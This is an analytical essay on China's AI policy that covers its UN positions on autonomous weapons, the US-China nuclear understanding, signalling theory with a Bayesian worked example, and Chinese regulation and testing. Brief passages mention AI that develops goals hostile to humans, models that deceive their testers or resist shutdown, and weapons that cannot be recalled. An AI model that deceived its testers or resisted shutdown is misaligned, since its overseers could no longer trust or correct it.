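Companies also used the idea of a race with China to support opposite policies, which makes it a poor guide to what Beijing is doing. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports because China might build powerful AI first, whereas Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world.

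A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some of them have legitimate concerns. The research explains why the story spread, but only evidence from China can show whether it is true. Transformer also has connections of its own, since its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and supported research groups that helped shape the export controls.

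The story may also help bring about the race it describes. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the United States released its plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### If Beijing changes its mind

Even if China's leaders are not racing now, they could start. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said in December 2025 that he was thankful Beijing did not seem convinced about AGI. But he warned that a latecomer has to sacrifice more, and that dangerous outcomes were very possible if Beijing changed its mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Party would come to take AGI seriously.

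Outsiders might not notice the change for some time. The Politburo could decide at a single meeting and publish nothing, just as nobody announced the economic planners' role in AI policy. The state can also redirect private companies when it considers an interest vital, as Graylin acknowledges. Thompson's interviews in September 2026 suggested that experts had already become less certain that China was not pursuing AGI.

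The best reason for caution about Chan's and Sheehan's reading is that it describes intentions at a particular time, which leaders can quickly change. But China's limited computing power restricts what a sudden decision could achieve. Building the chip factories and data centres it lacks would take years, and foreigners would probably see some of the construction. Stealing an American model would be a quicker way to catch up, and much harder to detect.

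New beliefs about AGI could also make Chinese leaders more cautious. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at top Chinese laboratories consider an existential threat distant because their models still trail the American ones. That view may change as the models improve. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and leaders who came to believe its warning might either move carefully or hurry.

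## Military AI: what China's support for limits covers

Chinese leaders have not defined what would count as losing control of a civilian AI system, but Chinese diplomats have been much more precise about weapons. Outsiders can therefore compare what China says it wants to ban with what the ban would cover.

On 13 April 2018, China's delegation told a group of government experts in Geneva that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China as one of 26 countries calling for a ban. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had rejected one, so China seemed to disagree with the other major military powers.

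When the campaigners asked for details, the Chinese delegation said that the ban would apply only to the use of the weapons. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) notes that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The two announcements were compatible, because a country that accepted a ban on use could still design, test and build the weapons.

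### The five conditions

A few days earlier, China had given the group a position paper that listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapons in the last column of the table are hypothetical.

| Condition | China's explanation | A weapon that would fall outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough charge to kill | A drone swarm that finds targets and passes them to artillery |
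| Autonomy | No human intervenes during the entire task | A drone that chooses its targets but lets an operator redirect it on the way |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Any weapon with a working off switch, even if nobody has time to use it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A missile that attacks only vehicles it recognises as tanks |
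| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A weapon whose software stays the same after launch |

The ban covers only weapons that meet all five conditions. According to Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), China kept this requirement through the 2025 talks.

The fourth condition leaves out a kind of weapon that human rights groups fear. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports their warning that someone could program a swarm to kill everyone wearing a red sweater or speaking a certain language. Such a swarm selects its victims, so it doesn't kill "regardless of targets". Weapons that do meet the condition are already illegal to use, because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks. The fifth condition leaves out any weapon whose training ends before it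 reaches the battlefield.

Probably no commander would want a weapon that met all five conditions, because it might attack friendly troops and nobody could call it back. So China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would give up very little under a ban on such weapons.

The expert group's own draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon much more broadly, as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. However, this definition only determines which weapons the talks cover, and countries could still decide to ban very few of them.

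### Ambiguity or a first step?

Kania calls China's position on lethal autonomous weapons strategic ambiguity. In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on these weapons. Its April 2018 paper did not mention a protocol, but days later its delegation asked for a ban. Kania suggests that China wanted credit from supporters of a ban while keeping its freedom to build the weapons. It may also have hoped to put pressure on democracies, whose voters care more about the subject. She connects this with the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", in which a country uses law to restrict its opponent and justify itself.

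Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of human control, and say China supports a ban on autonomous weapons while promoting a narrow idea of what they are. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

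China may instead have been following ordinary diplomatic practice when it supported a ban only on use. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal, and narrow proposals have the best chance. China's model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, one of the few bans the parties have agreed on. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their development.

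Some other governments want even fewer limits than China does. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Türkiye said the expert group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

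The precedent explains the limit to use better than it explains the five conditions. Armies were already developing blinding lasers when countries banned them, whereas no army is known to want a weapon that meets all of China's conditions. Kania's reading therefore explains the conditions better. But she also doubted that the PLA would use fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders centralise control and hesitate to trust even their human subordinates. China's diplomats may therefore be sincere in opposing such weapons, since the army may never have wanted them.

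### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In December 2021 China submitted a second paper, on military AI in general. According to China Daily, it asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent, keep weapon systems under human control and set up an international mechanism open to everyone. Ambassador Li Song, who presented it, opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* concluded that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power. That is probably true, but most governments publish such papers partly for that reason.

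China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have all five characteristics, and countries could consider banning them as they banned blinding lasers. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate them.

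The 2022 paper was a modest step forward because it proposes at least national rules for a weapon that misses one condition. In 2018 such a weapon did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon at all. But many weapons fit neither of the paper's classes. A missile that attacks only tanks but cannot be recalled falls outside the unacceptable class because it discriminates between targets, and outside the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it. The swarm that hunts people in red sweaters also fits neither class. The paper introduces its five characteristics as "not limited to" those listed. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, even though the wording sounds like an offer to widen it.

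Chinese officials say that weapons must stay under human control. In the Lieber Institute's article, Mako concludes that China has in mind a person "on the loop", who supervises a weapon and can step in, rather than one who approves each attack. The officials' statements can therefore mean something much looser than many listeners assume.

### What China said and did at the UN

China has repeatedly abstained when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on lethal autonomous weapons. It abstained in 2023, when 164 states voted for a resolution on them (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), and again in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on rules. Five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against, and China abstained again.

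China officially says the time is not right. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after countries have agreed on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a report that included such a description. China welcomed the report, while Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced important changes at the last minute. The report at least partly met one of China's preconditions, but China still abstained the next month, which is a reason to doubt that the preconditions are the real obstacle. However, China has long said that the CCW is the right place for these talks, so it may have abstained because it objected to the General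 Assembly's involvement.

The CCW's review conference in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). China could have blocked this compromise but did not. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

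Some Chinese officials have gone further in speeches than their government has in its papers. In September 2025 the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that the world should prevent lethal autonomous weapons from emerging, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue defence conference in Singapore, said China opposed the "development and use" of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control (Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*).

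China would be making a major change from its 2018 position if it formally extended its proposed ban to development, but an answer at a conference is weak evidence that it has. Meng also repeated that a treaty must wait until conditions are mature, and he did not define a lack of human control. If he meant only weapons with all five characteristics, extending the ban to their development would make little difference.

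Meng also warned of "technological loss of control" and of scenes from the film *The Terminator* coming true. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, had referred to the same film in March and spoken of "technological runaway", probably another translation of *shikong*. The warning looks like an agreed line. Jiang was answering reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, so his warning was also a criticism of the United States.

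### Summits outside the UN

China has been less willing to sign declarations at the summits on responsible military AI, which governments hold outside the UN. It endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

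Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, gave three reasons for China's refusal: the principles were vague, the framework might entrench Western dominance, and China needed room to research and deploy military AI while it was catching up. The complaint about vagueness is unconvincing, since China uses similarly vague terms in its own papers, which call for weapons that are "secure, credible, reliable and manageable". The need for room to develop is more plausible, and it would also explain the narrow 2018 definition. But Jin, as a reporter for a city newspaper, does not speak for the army or the Foreign Ministry.

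### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

At their November 2024 meeting, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding does not define control or cover the systems that advise or alert the person deciding.

BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a scenario that American and Chinese experts raised in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. An AI system could launch a cyberattack that interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving the other side only minutes to work out whether a war has begun. A person would still decide whether to fire, as the two leaders agreed, but an automated attack would have created the crisis. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, adds that false or corrupted data could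 lead to a hasty launch.

Two participants proposed ways to close these gaps. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, each country could claim to have such control while allowing very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has formally adopted the proposals.

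Analysts value the understanding differently because they expect different things from it. MIRI includes it among China's promising signals, and the experts in the dialogue treat it as a principle that the two countries can extend. It gives diplomats something to build on, as a first agreement between rivals on a nuclear subject. Sceptics can reply that neither leader would have wanted a machine to make the decision anyway, and neither side can check the other's systems. In September 2026 the two governments were still divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*.

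A later UN vote suggests that the narrow wording suited the United States as well as China. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, not only over the final decision to fire. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine states that voted against. China was not among them, but it may have abstained rather than voted in favor.

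### What the army's writing can prove

Chinese military writers call future combat "intelligentized" (智能化) warfare, and expect AI to transform how armies fight. Kania found that the PLA was working on drone swarms, electronic warfare and AI that helps commanders make decisions. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Such a weapon would fall outside the ban that China's diplomats proposed in 2018, because it distinguishes between targets.

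Chinese diplomats state this ambition openly. In A Coruña, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry, who led the Chinese delegation, called for weapons to remain under human control. He also said that China would "advance military intelligentization" without joining an arms race. Human control is consistent with intelligentization if it means supervision.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, emphasized rivalry more in an April 2026 article in the Party journal *Qiushi*. He described military AI as a key front in the great powers' technological contest, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). But Chen does not command troops or buy weapons, and in his September essay he put warfare last among six risks. His article is good evidence that senior officials see military AI as a competition, but much weaker evidence of which weapons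 China is building.

Doctrine can show what an army is preparing for and what it considers legitimate. The PLA's writing rules out the idea that China gave up autonomous weapons in 2018, but it cannot show that a weapon works or that Xi would allow its use. Officers also write to explore ideas, and the dictionary is 15 years old. Kania (2020) warned in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that outsiders could hardly judge how advanced the weapons advertised as "autonomous" were.

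Legal reviews would be better evidence. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires it to check whether each new weapon is lawful. A published review of an autonomous drone could show how much supervision the PLA considers sufficient. Mako notes that China discloses very little about these reviews, and that other major powers are similarly secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building.

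## Testing the readings against what China did next

Unlike the Chinese army's legal reviews, much of what civilian regulators do is public, because companies have to know which rules to follow. An analyst who thinks a speech shows real concern about dangerous AI should expect certain rules to follow within a year or two, and can later check whether they did. Before checking, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the speech, since nearly every government says it takes AI safety seriously.

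### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker faces no direct penalty for making it, even insincerely. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker who knows something sends a message to a listener who doesn't, and the listener chooses a response that affects them both. Their standard example uses a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, which could stand for how worried a government is about AI. The speaker knows the number and always wants a somewhat stronger response than the listener would choose with the same information. If the difference is 0.1, the speaker cannot credibly report the exact number, because the listener would expect exaggeration. The speaker can convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the difference is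 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from the message.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar things, although it will often be vague. Beijing and Washington would both want to know quickly about an AI agent that had broken into a hospital's computers, so a Chinese warning about one would probably be credible. Their interests conflict on a slowdown because each might gain if only the other slowed down, so a general assurance from either government would be much less credible.

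A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere speaker would find burdensome. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways to send one in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs by spending resources in advance, such as by moving troops to a border. It can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. In AI policy, training specialists to test models for dangerous abilities would sink costs. Setting a deadline for every developer to pass those tests would tie the government's hands, though perhaps less in China than in a country where opponents can campaign on broken promises.

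On 6 November 2026 China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The ratification shows that China was serious about the organisation, which takes money and diplomatic effort to run. But it is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI, because a government that only wanted influence in developing countries would make the same effort.

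China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration committed it to much less. In November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, where China joined 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate against them. Sheehan considered the signature significant but noted that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Chinese officials had also repeatedly worried that other countries would exclude them from international rule-making. Either fear of AI or fear of exclusion would have led China to sign, so the signature is weak evidence of which fear mattered more in Beijing.

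The choice of negotiators can be more informative. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the May 2024 talks on AI between American and Chinese officials in Geneva. The Americans brought some of their most technical specialists, while the Chinese delegation came more from the foreign affairs side and had other priorities, and the talks stalled. Beijing could easily have sent engineers, but they would have faced detailed questions about what China was doing.

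### A worked example

Analysts can use Bayes's rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about China.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing will require developers to test their models for frontier risks, such as loss of control, within two years. Xi then gives a speech about keeping AI under human control. The analyst thinks he would give it with probability 0.9 if Beijing is going to require the tests, and 0.6 if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, Beijing would go on to require tests in 300, and Xi would give the speech in 270 of those. He would also give it in 420 of the other 700. The speech therefore raises the chance of tests to 270 out of 690, or 39 per cent:

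P(tests | speech) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

Suppose instead that regulators publish a binding draft rule on such tests. The analyst thinks they would do so with probability 0.5 if the requirement is coming and 0.05 if it is not. The same calculation raises the probability of a requirement from 30 per cent to 81 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability if Beijing will require tests | Probability if it will not | 30 per cent becomes |
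|---|---|---|---|
| One speech | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39 per cent |
| A binding draft rule | 0.5 | 0.05 | 81 per cent |
| No draft rule by the time the analyst looks | 0.5 | 0.95 | 18 per cent |
| One slogan five times, wrongly counted as independent | 0.9 each time | 0.6 each time | 76 per cent |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the speech and 10 for the draft rule. The draft is stronger evidence even though the analyst thinks a speech is more likely than a draft whatever Beijing plans. The absence of a draft is also evidence, and here it outweighs the speech.

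In the last row, the analyst multiplies by 1.5 five times and becomes almost as confident as if Beijing had published a rule. This is a mistake because officials repeat a phrase once Xi has adopted it, whether or not new rules are coming. If each of the four later repetitions were 95 per cent likely when tests were coming and 90 per cent likely when they were not, all five together would raise the chance of tests only to 44 per cent.

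ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control. He had asked for the first four in April 2025 and for human control in October 2023. An analyst who had already taken those earlier requests into account should have changed their mind very little on hearing them again.

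The result for the draft rule depends heavily on the 0.05 figure, which is right only if Chinese regulators rarely publish a strict draft and then abandon it. They do sometimes retreat, as in 2023, when the CAC replaced its strict draft on generative AI with a much weaker regulation within three months. If the right figure were 0.2, the draft would raise the chance of tests to 52 per cent instead of 81. Analysts can improve such guesses by checking what China did after earlier statements.

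### What followed earlier promises and predictions

| Statement or prediction | What had happened by early December 2026 | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: the State Council says it will work towards an AI law | The government delayed the law, then promised in 2026 to speed it up | An official draft open to the public |
| July 2024: the Party calls for a system to oversee AI safety | Scientists founded CnAISDA, and TC260 set up an AI safety working group | Compulsory tests for loss of control |
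| February and April 2025: the national emergency plan includes AI, and Xi calls for emergency response | TC260 issued an emergency guide in September 2025 | Detailed preparation for frontier risks |
| April 2025: Xi calls for faster law-making, and Singer expects imminent regulation | The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law; regulators issued rules on companion chatbots and a policy on agents | Duties for companies under the law's AI clause; a final safety standard for agents |
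| July 2026: Sheehan predicts that regulators will add cyber tests before release | One company had to add safeguards against malicious code | Any announced cyber test for registration |
| July 2026: Reuters reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to its best models | Ministries drafted export controls in October and made exporters register at once | The licensing rules, which were still a draft in October |

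The 2024 call for oversight allows the fairest test, because Sheehan said at the time that he would watch whether China created or strengthened institutions for frontier safety, and whether regulators began to require the kinds of tests that state-backed laboratories were developing. CnAISDA met the first condition in name but had no power over companies. The new working group at TC260 is more promising. Until 2026, a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing handled most of the committee's work on AI safety. The new group is led by Zhou Bowen and has vice-chairs from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and the national centre for evaluating information security. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. The group could write compulsory tests but has not yet done so.

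The emergency measures show how easily an analyst can credit a speech with work that was already under way. Zhang and colleagues report that the emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases. The plan came out two months before Xi asked for emergency response systems, and TC260 had published a draft of its emergency guide in December 2024. The final guide has ten categories of incident, four levels of severity, and procedures from preparation to recovery. The guide would look like a direct result of Xi's speech to anyone who did not know about the draft.

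Zhang and colleagues infer from the plan that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They may be right, but the list also includes network data security, which covers many smaller incidents. Concordia AI found that the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly.

Singer's prediction of imminent regulation was partly right. In October 2025 the legislature added the AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the clause sets no detailed duties for companies but gives later rules a basis in national law. It is therefore better evidence of where policy was heading than of how urgent legislators thought regulation was. A legislature that mainly wanted to promote AI could have passed the same clause,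 since the clause also provides for support to the industry.

Wagner and Zhou were more cautious in DigiChina, writing that the speech might not speed up the standards bodies. Their forecast was more accurate, and the emergency guide is consistent with it. The rules on companion chatbots and agents came a year later and deal more with particular products than with the most capable models.

### The national AI law

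A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina recorded in 2023. Singer and Sheehan write that the government then put the law off to help Chinese companies catch up, and made smaller changes to existing rules instead.

Officials have since revived it, but the verbs they use have been a good guide to how far it would get. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature's standing committee, promised only to step up research on AI legislation. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) contrasts this with the laws he planned to formulate that year, including one on public-interest litigation and one on transnational corruption. The legislature passed both on 6 November, and People's Daily Online mentions no AI law among that day's votes.

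In May, the State Council went further than Zhao and promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* quotes the promise from the plan's preface, where the State Council can state an aim without committing to a particular bill.

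On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, again said that the government was speeding up AI legislation. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that Wang promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and said that developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The NDRC would also ease the burden with transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision.

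Work on the law is therefore active again but far from finished. Legal 500 found no official draft, although both the 2025 and 2026 legislative plans mention AI legislation. Readers may come across a "draft AI law" because several groups of legal scholars have written their own. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the third such draft, from a group based at Nanjing University. These drafts can influence the government but don't show what it has decided.

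### Testing before release

In July 2026 Sheehan made a more specific prediction in a ChinaTalk interview. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sheehan expected that, as a Chinese company approached the same level, the CAC would add tests for cyberattacks to its pre-release checks. Its existing rules did not require them. If a model suddenly reached that level, he thought government bodies would get access first, then selected companies, and everyone else later.

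Some signs of this had already appeared. After a CAC enforcement campaign, the company MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. The staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's limits on cyber offence also fit the prediction, but the companies may have acted on their own initiative.

The official record does not yet show the change. The CAC's notice of 20 November (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026) reports that 133 more services had registered in two months, for a total of 1,245. It still cites the CAC's 2023 regulation as the basis for registration and mentions no new tests. The CAC could have added some without announcing them, since the notice does not list the existing tests either. It may also be too early to judge, because one American think tank did not expect a Chinese model at the level of Mythos until February 2027.

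Other agencies have begun to look beyond what chatbots say. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities were building a set of tests that would cover false answers and data leaks. On 6 December the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau published the results of its inspections of registered AI services. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the police complained that most operators focused on stopping models from saying the wrong thing and could not show that they controlled how data and outputs were used. The police added that registration is required to enter the market but does not prove that a service is safe. These concerns go well beyond censorship but do not include models that deceive their testers.

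The research firm SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The firm examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had results by launch. The companies may have tested more models in private, but Sheehan's prediction was still far from coming true.

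### A binding rule with mixed motives

The export controls proposed in October followed a report much more quickly, after three months. In July, after Reuters reported that regulators might limit foreign access to China's best models, Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing wanted the kind of control over powerful models that Washington was already exercising. In October, two ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. The restrictions would cover the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

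The ministries were also willing to burden companies seeking customers abroad with registration. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters had to register from the day of the announcement, which no earlier revision of the list had required.

The draft is good evidence that Beijing regards its best models as strategic assets, but it does not show that fear of losing control was the main motive. It also covers solar and biomedical technology, in which China has a commercial lead to protect. It exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and offers easier licensing for other open-source exports, whereas a government chiefly afraid of misuse would worry most about models that anyone can download. The draft also differs from the draft rule in the worked example because it requires no test of what a model might do.

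### A rival predictor: how secure leaders feel

Singer and Sheehan's method of predicting Chinese regulation relies much less on official statements about risk. They argue that leaders tighten control when they feel technologically secure and loosen it when they feel behind. Economic growth also encourages tighter control, because a strong economy can absorb the cost of a crackdown. They divide the history into four periods.

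| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Very little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI; delay of the AI law |
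| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek's success | Weak | Early signs of tightening |

This account explains some cases better than the speeches do. Xi called for controllable AI in 2018, but little regulation followed while the government was trying to catch up. The Party's 2024 call for oversight also came when leaders felt China was behind, and it produced no binding rule on frontier risks. Since 2025, regulators have introduced compulsory labels for AI-generated content, rules for companion chatbots and draft export controls, as we would expect of a more confident government. Graylin and colleagues add that by mid-2026 China's shortage of computing power had become a "managed condition" rather than a crisis.

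The evidence is mixed. AI Safety in China found that the final rules on companion chatbots were stricter for children but softer in several other respects. Registration has also become easier. Companies held back models for three to six months in 2023, when approval worked like a licence, but Sheehan told ChinaTalk that it had since become more like a filing. Singer and Sheehan had expected that the weak economy might restrain regulators, which could explain both changes. However, their theory is hard to test because it allows for both tightening and loosening in the same period.

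They also write that 2025 was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and growth had moved in opposite directions. Yet their first period combines solid growth with a belief that China was behind, which supports the part of their theory about technology better than the part about the economy. In any case, four periods chosen after the event are a weak basis for a forecast.

A more serious limit is that the theory predicts the amount of control but not its purpose. A confident government could restrict travel by AI researchers, as officials reportedly did at DeepSeek in 2025, without asking anyone to test whether a model resists shutdown. Analysts can still use the theory to choose a starting probability before they hear a speech. A figure above 30 per cent might be reasonable when Chinese leaders feel secure, and a lower one when they feel behind.

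If Singer and Sheehan are right, American chip controls could have the side effect of making Beijing less willing to regulate Chinese companies, because the controls keep those companies behind.

### What the two mistakes cost

*Over-reading* a text means inferring more about beliefs or plans than it supports, while *under-reading* means dismissing an informative text. An American official who over-read Xi's speeches might stop insisting on checks because China seemed likely to introduce safety tests. If the tests never came, American companies could have slowed down while a rival took fewer precautions. An official who under-read the speeches might refuse an exchange of test methods that would have helped both countries prevent an accident.

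Whether it is worse to wrongly trust a hopeful reading or to wrongly dismiss it depends on the decision. Acting on the reading makes sense if its probability is greater than the harm from wrongly trusting it divided by the combined harm from both mistakes. Suppose dropping an American safeguard when the reading is wrong would do four times as much harm as keeping it when the reading is right. The official should then be at least 80 per cent sure of the reading before dropping the safeguard. For a meeting between experts, wrongly refusing might do four times as much harm as wrongly agreeing, so 20 per cent would be enough. In the worked example, the probability of 39 per cent after a single speech is high enough to hold the meeting but too low to drop the safeguard. The 81 per cent after a draft rule is barely high enough to drop it.

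*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says American leaders probably won't take Chinese rhetoric seriously while Chinese companies' safety practices are so poor. It says binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 would be more convincing. That law requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death. That standard is sensible for major American concessions, but too strict for a low-risk exchange of information.

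The same author put the chance that DeepSeek was privately running first-rate tests for dangerous abilities at less than one in five. In November 2026 DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and they had agreed on the fee in advance. By accepting the risk of embarrassing results, DeepSeek sent a more credible signal than any pledge. But no law required the assessment, and it does not show what tests DeepSeek runs itself.

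Analysts will probably notice over-reading sooner than under-reading, because they can see when an expected rule fails to appear but cannot observe the cooperation that a more trusting government would have achieved. Secrecy in China makes both mistakes harder to correct. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Foreign analysts could therefore miss both a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory and the precautions that followed it.
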